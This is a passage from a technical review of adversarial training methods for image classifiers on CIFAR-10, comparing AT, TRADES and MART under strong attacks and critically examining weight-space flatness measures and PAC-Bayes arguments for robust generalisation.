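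With a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES scored 53.83% under AutoAttack and AT scored 52.19%. With 0.0002, the scores were 50.94% and 48.72%. TRADES therefore led by 1.6 or 2.2 points at the same weight decay. But AT at 0.0005 beat TRADES at 0.0002 by 1.25 points under AutoAttack and by 2.0 points under PGD-10. The PGD-10 margin is close to AT's 1.8-point lead in Rice and colleagues' test with their own PGD. Their comparison controlled for early stopping, but AT had the better weight decay.

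The AutoAttack scores of the released models have the same weakness. Croce and Hein measured nearly equal scores for Rice and colleagues' AT network (53.42%) and the TRADES network (53.08%), but the AT network is twice as wide, and wider networks tend to be more robust.

### Gradient masking in MART

For MART, the choice of test attack matters more. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* gives robust accuracies for Wide ResNets under several attacks, including CW and SPSA. CW is a 100-step PGD attack that maximises the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, instead of cross-entropy. SPSA estimates a direction from the network's outputs, without using its gradients.

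| Attack | Standard AT | TRADES | MART | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 56.10% | 56.33% | 58.56% | 62.60% |
| PGD-100 | 55.79% | 56.07% | 57.88% | 62.22% |
| CW | 54.19% | 54.20% | 54.58% | 60.47% |
| SPSA | 61.40% | 61.10% | 58.90% | 67.60% |
| AutoAttack | 52.60% | 53.08% | 51.10% | 59.53% |

MART leads AT by 2.5 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 1.5 points under AutoAttack. The lead is still 2.1 points under PGD-100, but replacing the attack's cross-entropy loss with the logit difference cuts it to 0.4 points with the same number of steps. Much of MART's apparent advantage therefore arises because cross-entropy gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist.

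The SPSA scores support this reading. The gradient-based PGD-20 is a much stronger attack than SPSA against AT, which scores 5.3 points lower under it. Against MART the two attacks are almost equally strong, as we would expect if MART's gradients are less useful to an attacker.

The table has two limitations. Each figure is the highest that any checkpoint reached against that attack, so a method's PGD-20 and AutoAttack scores may come from different checkpoints. The AutoAttack scores for TRADES and robust self-training equal those that Croce and Hein measured on the original released models, so they probably don't come from newly trained networks. The second problem doesn't affect the MART and AT scores.

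Gowal and colleagues saw the same masking in their own MART networks. In the most extreme case, a Wide ResNet-70-16 trained with extra images had 71.08% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Masking also complicates early stopping, since a checkpoint can score well under PGD on the held-out images because its masking is strongest. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend using strong attacks to choose the checkpoint as well as for the final test.

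### Gradient masking in TRADES

TRADES can mask gradients too, but this seems rare at the settings behind its CIFAR-10 results. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with the TRADES weight $\beta$ set to 3. Two runs differed only in their random seed. The first scored 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack, and the second scored 28.7% and 10.4%. Choosing between them by PGD-10 accuracy would have favoured the second network, which was about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, alone reduced that network's accuracy to 12.2%.

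Li and colleagues trace the problem to the KL term, which the attack maximises and training minimises. Training can lower this term by making the gradient uninformative, so that the attack misses large divergences that still exist. When this masking began in one run, accuracy on adversarial training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones, and the gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

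A run counted as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. With batches of 256, all ten runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable at $\beta=1$, seven of ten at $\beta=3$ and none of ten at $\beta=6$. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at $\beta=1$ and none of the twelve at $\beta=3$ or $\beta=6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. Training against worst-case shifts of the weights, a method meant to flatten the loss surface, did not eliminate it.

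Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline. Their warning is reasonable for CIFAR-100 and for small $\beta$. For CIFAR-10 with the usual $\beta=6$, their own counts give little reason for doubt, and TRADES still outperforms AT under strong attacks in experiments by Gowal and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues.

### Which differences exceed the sampling error

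Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with all these methods and measured robustness and flatness. They used PGD-7 on 500 test images for early stopping and AutoAttack on 1,000 others to estimate robust error.

| Method | Robust error, early-stopped | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 54.6% | 62.8% |
| TRADES | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| MART | 54.7% | 61.0% |
| AT with extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% |

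A different sample of 1,000 images would have given somewhat different figures. For an error rate of 54.6%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.546\times 0.454}{1000}}\approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the samples are independent. Here both networks face the same images, which reduces the uncertainty, because images on which they both succeed or both fail cancel out. If exactly one of the two networks fails on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point.

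With early stopping, TRADES leads AT by 1.2 points, or 12 images. This lead would exceed two standard errors only if the two networks' outcomes differed on fewer than about 4% of the images, which is unlikely for networks trained with different objectives. MART trails AT by one image. The extra unlabelled images reduce the error by 5.7 points, and TRADES leads AT by 6.1 points at the end of training. Both differences exceed two standard errors, even with the larger standard error of 2.2 points.

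Gowal and colleagues' comparison is more precise because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. With the same 10% disagreement, the standard error of a difference falls to about 0.3 points, well below the 1.1-point gain of TRADES. Their ± 0.23 measures how much the score changes when AT is retrained and tested on the same images. The gain is also large compared with that variation, but a single selected score for TRADES doesn't show how much its own results vary between runs.

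Comparisons from 2025 still report margins of this size. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), a new method beat the best of four baselines, which included AT, TRADES and MART, by 0.40 to 2.17 points under AutoAttack on three datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also compares a new method, BETA, with AT, TRADES and MART, and emphasises its advantage at the last checkpoint. A method can lead at that checkpoint because it overfits less or because its peak robustness is higher.

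With early stopping, strong attacks and equal training settings, TRADES has a real but small advantage of roughly 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-10. MART's advantage is doubtful, because under strong attacks it scored 1.1 points above AT in Gowal and colleagues' experiment but 1.5 points below AT in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Extra images add about 6 to 8 points.

Explaining TRADES also requires distinguishing its peak robustness from its resistance to overfitting. In Stutz and colleagues' experiment, AT lost 8.2 points between the early-stopped checkpoint and the end of training, whereas TRADES lost only 3.3, so most of TRADES's lead at the end of training came from overfitting less. Flatness might explain that difference without explaining the much smaller lead that remains when both methods stop early.

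## What flatness means for a robust loss

A loss surface is flat where small moves change the loss little. For an adversarially trained network, this definition does not specify whether the inputs or the weights move, how far they move, or whether the attack is recomputed after the move. Researchers have chosen differently on each point, and their measures can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

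### The input landscape and the weight landscape

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* distinguishes the input loss landscape from the weight loss landscape. The input loss landscape is the loss on an image as a function of the perturbation $\delta$, with the weights fixed. The weight loss landscape is the robust loss $\rho(w)$ as a function of the weights $w$. Standard AT minimises $\rho(w)$ on the training images.

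Standard AT flattens the input landscape directly, because it minimises the highest loss within $\epsilon$ of each image. Its objective doesn't include the loss at neighbouring weights.

A linear classifier shows how the two landscapes can differ. Suppose its score for an image $x$ is $w\cdot x$ and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so that the margin $m=y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and a weight shift of length $r$ can lower it by up to $r\|x\|_2$. Only the first amount depends on the weights, so shrinking them makes the margin less sensitive to the attack but not to a weight shift of fixed length.

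Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the loss in weight space and in input space for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The network with ordinary training had 0.0% robust accuracy, and the one with adversarial training had 44.71%. In weight space both surfaces looked wide and flat, while in input space the robust network's surface was much flatter. They concluded that weight-space flatness has no obvious relationship with robustness. But they compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, and these differ most in the input landscape. The comparison doesn't test whether, among adversarially trained networks, those with flatter weight landscapes lose less robustness between training and test images.

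### Measures of flatness in weight space

The simplest way to judge flatness is to plot the robust loss along a random direction $d$ in weight space:

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d).$$

The length of $d$ has to suit the network, so Wu and colleagues used filter normalisation, a method from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer. If $d_{l,j}$ is the part of $d$ that belongs to filter $j$ of layer $l$, the method replaces it with

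$$\frac{d_{l,j}}{\|d_{l,j}\|}\,\|w_{l,j}\|.$$

At $\alpha=1$, every filter has moved a distance equal to its own norm. Wu and colleagues repeated the plots with ten random directions and found similar shapes.

Li, Xu and colleagues showed that plots of flatness can mislead without normalisation. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images and again with batches of 8,192, then plotted the ordinary loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wider without weight decay and the large-batch solution looked wider with it, although the small-batch network generalised better both times. The plots mainly reflected the size of the weights, because a step of fixed length changes small weights proportionally more. With filter normalisation, the large-batch solutions looked slightly sharper, in line with their higher test error.

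To put numbers on flatness, Stutz and colleagues defined a neighbourhood of allowed weight shifts $\nu$ whose size is relative to each layer:

$$B_\xi(w)=\big\{\nu:\ \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2\ \text{for every layer } l\big\}.$$

Average-case and worst-case flatness are then

$$F_{\mathrm{avg}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu\in B_\xi(w)}\big[\rho(w+\nu)\big]-\rho(w),\qquad F_{\mathrm{worst}}(w)=\max_{\nu\in B_\xi(w)}\rho(w+\nu)-\rho(w).$$

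Lower values of both measures mean a flatter surface, despite their names. Both subtract $\rho(w)$, so adding a constant to the loss would change neither.

Stutz and colleagues calculated average-case and worst-case flatness on 1,000 test images. For the average case they used $\xi=0.5$, which allows shifts of up to half each layer's norm, and drew ten random shifts for each batch of 128 images. With $\xi=0.25$, fluctuations throughout training made it hard to measure how flatness changed during overfitting. For the worst case they searched for the most harmful shift by gradient ascent, with ten restarts and values of $\xi$ between 0.00075 and 0.005.

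Stutz and colleagues ran this search separately for each batch. If the search succeeds, the result is at least as high as the value given by the formula, because each batch gets the shift that raises its loss most. Worst-case flatness also varies between training runs. It fell from 6.49 to 5.1 when they retrained their AT baseline.

The last common measure is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss $L$ with respect to the weights. Where the gradient is zero, a small shift changes the loss by

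$$L(w+\nu)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12\,\nu^\top H\nu\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\nu\|_2^2 .$$

The largest eigenvalue therefore describes the worst case for very small shifts, while the average rise over random directions depends on the mean of all the eigenvalues. Suppose a network has ten million weights, one eigenvalue of 1,000 and all others zero. The curvature in the steepest direction is then ten million times the average, so a surface can be flat in nearly every random direction and very steep in a few others.

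These measures can disagree. Stutz and colleagues trained one network with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions. The network was flatter than the AT baseline in both the average case (0.28 against 1.21) and the worst case (1.80 against 6.48), but its largest Hessian eigenvalue was nearly three times the baseline's (5,773 against 1,990).

### Fixed and regenerated adversarial examples

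When the weights shift, the perturbations that did most harm to the original network may no longer be the worst ones. Wu and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues therefore ran PGD again on each shifted network. The alternative is to keep the perturbations $\delta_i^*$ found for the original weights:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{fix}}(w+\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f_{w+\nu}(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big).$$

The old perturbations are still available to a new attack, so $\rho_{\mathrm{fix}}(w+\nu)\le\rho(w+\nu)$. If the original attack found the exact maximum, the two losses are equal at $\nu=0$, so holding the examples fixed may understate the rise in loss but cannot overstate it.

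The linear classifier again shows how the loss on a fixed adversarial example can fall while the robust loss rises. With weights $(1,\,0.1)$, an image $(1,\,0)$ with label $+1$, and $\epsilon=0.5$, the worst perturbation is $(-0.5,\,-0.5)$. It leaves a margin of 0.45 and a logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, of 0.49. Changing the second weight to $-0.5$ raises the margin on this adversarial example to 0.75 and lowers the loss to 0.39. But a new attack would reverse the sign of the perturbation's second entry, which lowers the margin to 0.25 and raises the loss to 0.58.

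In this example the two surfaces differ only after the second weight changes sign, because until then the same perturbation remains the worst one. The choice between fixed and regenerated examples therefore matters most for large shifts, such as the 50% shifts in average-case flatness. It may matter less for a Hessian, which describes only very small shifts. A Hessian calculated on finished adversarial examples describes the fixed surface. Stutz and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues they report from the loss on clean images, without an attack.

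Wu and colleagues blame fixed examples for two earlier failures to link weight-space flatness with robustness, including the comparison by Yu and colleagues. A more basic problem with that comparison may be that its weight-space plots didn't show the robust loss. Yu and colleagues modelled them on those of Li, Xu and colleagues, who plotted the loss on clean images, and may have done the same.

The other study, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (Prabhu, Xu and colleagues, 2019), began with an ordinarily trained ResNet-32. The researchers generated one adversarial example for each CIFAR-10 training image, then fine-tuned the network for 200 epochs on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. To their surprise, every fine-tuned network had a sharper loss surface than the original.

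Fixed examples don't obviously explain this result, since they make a surface look too flat rather than too sharp. They could still distort the comparison if they masked sharpness more in some networks than in others. The result could also come from the training, because Prabhu and colleagues generated their adversarial examples only once, whereas standard AT generates new ones at every update. They also warned that fine-tuning an already trained network might itself produce sharper minima.

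Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the training method Wu and colleagues propose, also uses fixed examples. By default, AWP finds adversarial images for the current weights, then finds a weight shift that raises the loss on those same images, and updates the network at the shifted weights. The worst-case measure of Stutz and colleagues instead searches for the image perturbations and the weight shift together, so it can find combinations that AWP does not train against.

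Measured flatness also depends on the strength of the attack. If PGD misses harmful perturbations on either the original or the shifted network, the measured rise in loss will be wrong. Gradient masking can therefore distort flatness estimates, as it does robust accuracy.

### Rescaling the weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that many measures of flatness can change although the network's function stays the same. Take a two-layer network without bias terms, whose hidden layer uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero:

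$$f(x)=\max(0,\,x\,\theta_1)\,\theta_2 .$$

Multiplying $\theta_1$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the hidden values by $\alpha$, and dividing $\theta_2$ by $\alpha$ cancels this. The new network gives the same output for every input, so it also has the same robust loss and the same adversarial examples. But its Hessian becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-2}H_{11}&H_{12}\\ H_{21}&\alpha^{2}H_{22}\end{pmatrix},$$

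where $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$ contain the second derivatives within each layer, and the other two blocks those between layers. Dinh and colleagues proved that, for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, some choice of $\alpha$ makes the largest eigenvalue as large as you like. A network with excellent generalisation therefore has arbitrarily sharp equivalents.

An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays close to its minimum. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so the definition cannot distinguish flat minima from sharp ones.

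Layer-relative neighbourhoods avoid the objection by scaling the allowed shift with the weights. Suppose both weights and the input are 1, so the output is 1. Rescaling with $\alpha=10$ changes the weights to 10 and 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the second weight then raises the output to 1.1 in the original network but to 2 in the rescaled one, whereas increasing that weight by 10% raises the output to 1.1 in both. In general, the layer-relative neighbourhoods of the original and rescaled networks contain exactly the same functions. Worst-case flatness is therefore unchanged, and so is average-case flatness if the random shifts scale with the layer.

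Stutz and colleagues tested this on their ResNet-18 by halving or doubling the weights and biases of every convolutional layer. Batch normalisation cancels the change because it rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range.

| Scale of the weights | Robust error (AutoAttack) | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 62.8% | 7,936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
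| Original | 62.8% | 1,990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Doubled | 62.8% | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

Changing the weights by a factor of two in either direction changes the eigenvalue by about a factor of four, as expected of a second derivative. Stutz and colleagues attribute the small differences in the relative measures to randomness in the calculation.

Rescaling a single ReLU neuron can still change the relative measures of flatness, even though it leaves the function unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with one incoming weight of 1. With $\xi=0.5$, the allowed shift in this layer is about 0.7. If you multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the allowed shift grows to about 50. That shift could overwhelm the second neuron, whose incoming weight is still 1.

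*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) describes another such change. The final layer has one row of weights for each class, and adding the same vector to every row raises all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it also changes the layer's norm, and Opazo proves that a flatness score based on this norm can grow without limit. The same change can enlarge a layer-relative neighbourhood, because the allowed shift in the weights is proportional to the norm. Even the ordinary convention of setting one class's row to zero gives, on average over the choice of class, twice the squared norm of rows that sum to zero.

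These examples show that layer-relative flatness still depends partly on how the weights represent a function. But networks trained by different methods may not differ in these ways, so the measure could still compare them fairly in practice.

### Rescaling the logits

Changing the scale of the logits is a more serious problem, because training methods do differ in how confident they make a network. Halving the weights and biases of the final layer halves every logit but leaves all decisions and adversarial examples the same. The layer-relative neighbourhood shrinks in proportion, so it contains the same shifted networks as before, each with halved logits. Flatness still changes, because cross-entropy depends on the size of the logits.

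Suppose a binary classifier with logistic loss misclassifies an adversarial image with a margin of $-2$, where the margin $m$ is the correct logit minus the wrong one. A weight shift moves the margin to $-3$, and the loss rises from 2.13 to 3.05, an increase of 0.92. In a second network whose logits are always half as large, the same shift moves the margin from $-1$ to $-1.5$, and the loss rises from 1.31 to 1.70, an increase of 0.39. The second network seems more than twice as flat, although the two networks make the same decisions before and after the shift.

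Averaging over opposite shifts doesn't remove the effect. If the original margin is equally likely to move to $-3$ or to $-1$, the loss rises by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.024 when the logits are halved. For a correctly classified image, halving the logits can instead make the loss rise more. A fall in the margin from 4 to 3 raises the loss by 0.030, whereas with halved logits the fall is from 2 to 1.5 and raises it by 0.074.

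The effect on a whole network therefore depends on its mix of images. Late in standard AT, confident mistakes account for most of the excess robust loss on test images, so smaller logits will probably make the surface flatter. If the logits shrink towards zero, the loss on CIFAR-10 approaches $\ln 10\approx2.30$ for every image and every shift in the neighbourhood, so the flatness measure approaches zero while robust accuracy stays the same.

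A published model trained with hypersphere embedding resembles this case. It was the flattest of the eight RobustBench models that Stutz and colleagues measured, with an average-case flatness value of 0.08. It misclassified only 14.9% of clean test images, but its average clean loss was 1.84, equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of about 16% on every image. Its robust error under AutoAttack was 45.8%. The model of Carmon and colleagues had a lower robust error, 40.8%, despite a much higher average-case flatness value of 0.70. The comparison shows that the flattest model need not be the most robust, but it doesn't prove that low confidence produced the low flatness value, because the two models differ in other ways too.

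Other research links confidence and curvature directly. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues for the final layer of a convolutional network. For one image it is

$$\|h\|_2^2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

where $h$ is the vector of features that enters the layer and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The correct label doesn't appear in this formula. With two classes, the sum over $k$ is 0.5 when both have a probability of 50%, and about 0.02 when one has 99%, even if that class is wrong.

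A confident mistake therefore has low curvature in the final layer, but its slope can still be steep. In the illustration, the slope at a margin of $-2$ accounts for 0.88 of the actual rise of 0.92. On misclassified images, greater confidence can thus lower a Hessian measure and raise the worst-case flatness measure.

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) connect curvature with calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Let $m_\epsilon$ be the lowest margin that a perturbation within the budget can produce. They prove that constant multiples of the average of $e^{-m_\epsilon}$ bound both the calibration error and a standard approximation to the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The eigenvalue bound also requires a limit on how strongly the weights affect the logits.

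In experiments with small, ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, Morosini and colleagues found that calibration error and curvature rose and fell together on training images, with average correlations from 0.63 to 0.92 across five optimisers. On test images the link was much less consistent, and for the Muon optimiser the correlation was slightly negative. Two quantities can share an upper bound without either causing the other, so the theorem doesn't show that flatness improves calibration.

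*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) reports that networks can fit all their training data and be arbitrarily flat, so flatness alone can't guarantee generalisation. It also finds that gradient descent can reach the same sharpness by making the function smoother or by making its predictions more confident. Only a smoother function would suggest that the network has learned something simpler. A fair test of flatness should therefore compare networks with similar confidence, for example by adjusting their logits to a common scale.

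### Why plots mislead

How flat a loss surface looks can depend heavily on which directions are plotted. Stutz and colleagues plotted the robust loss of an AWP network on 128 test images along ten random directions and ten adversarial ones, chosen to raise the loss. The surface looked flatter than the AT baseline's in the random directions but very sharp in the adversarial ones. Random directions rarely line up with the few steepest ones, so plots along them can miss this sharpness. Wu and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions, although AWP trains against adversarial weight shifts. Their plots therefore can't show whether AWP flattens the surface in the directions it targets.

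A claim that AWP is flat or sharp needs to specify the distance as well as the direction. The adversarial plots extended to 2.5% of each layer's norm, at least five times as far as the worst-case measurements. Over those shorter distances, AWP had a worst-case flatness of 2.68, much better than the baseline's 6.48. Both results could be correct if the loss around the AWP network rises slowly at first and steeply further out.

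Even along random directions, it is hard to judge flatness by eye. A network that Stutz and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser looked less flat than the baseline, but its average-case flatness measure was 0.56, against the baseline's 1.21, and lower values mean flatter. A curve's height can distract from how much it rises, and its apparent width depends on the normalisation. When Stutz and colleagues normalised by filter instead of by layer, the surfaces generally looked flatter, mainly because the steps were shorter. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that, in some networks, filter normalisation doesn't stop the layers' outputs from changing uncontrollably. Wu and colleagues relied on such plots to find that TRADES, MART and robust self-training are flatter than standard AT, so their finding needs confirmation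 from numerical measures.

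## Why flat minima might narrow the robust gap

The usual argument for flatness compares two loss surfaces over the same weights, one for the training images and one for test images. Suppose the surfaces have the same shape, but the test surface is shifted slightly to one side. Training ends at the bottom of a valley in the training surface, which is a little way up the side of the matching valley in the test surface. This shift raises the test loss only a little if the valley is wide, but a lot if it is narrow.

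Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, with training loss $\tfrac12aw^2$ and test loss $\tfrac12a(w-s)^2$, where $a$ is the curvature and $s$ is the distance between the two minima. Training ends at $w=0$, where the test loss exceeds the training loss by $\tfrac12as^2$. If $s=0.1$, this gap is 0.01 when $a=2$ and 0.1 when $a=20$.

This conclusion assumes that the shift is the same for both curvatures. Suppose instead that the choice of training images changes the slope of the loss by a fixed amount $g$. The minima are then $g/a$ apart and the gap is $g^2/(2a)$, which is smaller when the surface is sharper. With $g=0.2$, the gap is still 0.01 for a curvature of 2, but only 0.001 for a curvature of 20. So the picture alone can't establish that flatness helps.

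### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory offers a more rigorous argument. It treats a network's weights as random and compares their distribution with a prior, a distribution over weights that doesn't depend on the training images. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used it to connect flatness with generalisation in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* applies their bound to adversarial training.

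Let $R(w)$ be the robust error on new images and $\hat R(w)$ the robust error on the $n$ training images. Add random noise $u$ to the trained weights, and let $P$ be the prior. With probability at least $1-\tau$ over the choice of training images,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)]\le \hat R(w)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)]-\hat R(w)}_{\text{flatness}}+\underbrace{4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\Big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\tfrac{2n}{\tau}\Big)}}_{\text{complexity}}.$$

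The left side is the average test error of noisy copies of the network. The flatness term is how much the noise raises the training error, and the complexity term grows with the divergence between the noisy weights and the prior. The bound assumes the training images are independent draws from the same distribution as the test images, and the attack finds the true worst case. The bound also requires a loss between 0 and 1, so Wu and colleagues count errors here, although they measure flatness with cross-entropy elsewhere.

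*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses a PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise added to the weights. The noise has a standard deviation proportional to the length of the weight vector, $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$, and the prior has the same spread but is centred on zero. The bound's complexity term is then the same for every network, so only training error and flatness can differ. Since the average rise in error can't exceed the worst rise, the paper argues that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains against the worst weight shifts, controls the bound.

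Several steps of this argument are weak. The training error $\hat R(w)$ is both added and subtracted, so it cancels, leaving only the claim that the noisy copies' test error is at most their training error plus the complexity term. Flatness matters only because it keeps the noisy copies' training error close to the trained network's. Bounding the trained network's own test error also requires assuming that it does no worse on new images than its noisy copies do on average. According to *S2O* (2026), later theory connects random and fixed weights by also limiting how strongly the network responds to changes.

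The step from average to worst-case weight changes is a more serious problem for this argument. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network from standard AT, its adversarial loss rose clearly only when the noise was as large as the weights. The flatness term in the bound was therefore probably close to zero at AWP's relative size of 0.005, even without AWP. A worst-case shift of that size raised the loss substantially, but the bound doesn't include worst-case shifts.

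Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, also consider AWP only loosely connected to the bound. They start from a different PAC-Bayes bound and derive an objective to minimise directly:

$$\hat L(w)+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2\hat L(w).$$

Here $\hat L$ is the robust training loss, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the prior, and $\beta$ is usually proportional to the number of training images. Flatness has a clearer role in this objective because the trace of the Hessian measures average curvature. The objective also keeps the weight norm, so a network that lowers its curvature by enlarging its weights increases that term. But the derivation ignores higher-order terms in $\sigma_0$, and the result still concerns random weights.

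Another problem is that the prior must not depend on the training images, but $\alpha\|w\|$ depends on the trained weights. Theorists can fix this by proving the bound in advance for a grid of noise sizes, which adds only a small logarithmic term.

Even a valid upper bound doesn't rank methods, because a method with a bound of 0.6 could have a test error of 0.5 while one with a bound of 0.7 has a test error of 0.4. This is a practical concern in ordinary training. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) reports that a bound with worst-case sharpness tracked generalisation better than the corresponding bound with random noise, even though the worst-case bound is always looser. Neither tracked it closely. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives their rank correlations with generalisation, from a comparison of over 10,000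 trained models, as 0.398 for the worst-case bound and 0.360 for the random-noise bound.

### The size of the complexity term

Neyshabur and colleagues give the KL divergence as $\|w\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for Gaussian noise and a prior with the same spread. Substituting $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$ gives $1/(2\alpha^2)$, but the AWP paper has $1/(2\alpha)$. With 50,000 images, $\alpha=0.005$ and $\tau=0.05$, the complexity term is 0.19 under the published formula and 2.53 under the correct one. The corrected bound therefore gives no information, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

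Even that calculation assumes a far larger shift in the weights than AWP allows. It adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $d$ weights, so the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, $\sqrt d$ is about 3,300. With $\alpha=0.005$, the noise vector is therefore about 17 times as long as the weight vector. AWP's limit of 0.005 instead applies to the length of the whole shift in each layer.

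If the noise is $\gamma$ times as long as the weight vector, then $\alpha=\gamma/\sqrt d$ and the complexity term is approximately

$$4\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n\gamma^2}}\approx\frac{42}{\gamma}.$$

Scaling the noise separately for each layer gives the same total. A better prior lowers it, because the prior's spread can differ from the noise's. The best spread for a prior centred on zero reduces the KL divergence to $\tfrac d2\ln(1+1/\gamma^2)$. The table gives the complexity term for both choices.

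| Length of noise relative to weights | Prior with the same spread as the noise | Prior with the best spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (AWP's limit) | 8,390 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 53 |
| 1 | 42 | 35 |
| 42 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The complexity term falls below 1 only when the noise vector is about 42 times as long as the weight vector. Noise that large would overwhelm the trained weights, so the network's error on ten classes would be near 90%, as with random guessing. No amount of noise therefore gives a useful guarantee for this network and these priors. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same conflict in a related bound, where more noise reduces the complexity term but raises the expected training loss.

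A generalisation bound can be too loose to be numerically useful and still identify the quantities that matter. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this with networks that all classified 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. Some had also learned extra images with random labels, and test error rose with the number of these images. Worst-case sharpness predicted test error poorly. Expected sharpness and weight norm together did better, because at the same sharpness the networks with higher test error had larger norms. This supports a joint role for flatness and norm in ordinary training, but it doesn't show that flatness alone explains generalisation.

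*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) reports a stronger result for fine-tuned models, a bound based on the trace of the Hessian that matches the scale of their observed gaps. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and a prior centred on that model can lie much closer to the final weights than one centred on zero. The networks in the AWP comparison of TRADES, MART and standard AT have no such starting point.

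### From flat weights to robust inputs

A separate argument is that flatness directly makes a network resistant to input changes. In a linear model, changing the input has the same effect as some change to the weights, so a model that tolerates weight changes should also tolerate input changes. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) extended this reasoning to deep networks.

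They split the network into a final layer with weights $W$ and everything before it, which turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$. For an attacked image $x'$ within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of $x$,

$$W\,h(x')=(W+\Delta\,WA)\,h(x),\qquad \Delta\le\frac{L\epsilon}{r},$$

where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix, $L$ limits how fast the features change with the input, and $r$ is the minimum length of the feature vector. The attack therefore acts like a shift of the final layer's weights with a relative size of at most $L\epsilon/r$. Expanding the loss around $W$ then limits its rise to

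$$\Delta\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W\ell\|+\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,\kappa+\text{remainder},\qquad \kappa=\|W\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2_W\ell .$$

Walter and colleagues drop the gradient term because the network is at a minimum. They bound the remainder by a multiple of $\epsilon^3$ that doesn't depend on flatness. Lower relative sharpness, their term for $\kappa$, then guarantees a larger radius within which the loss can't rise by more than a chosen amount.

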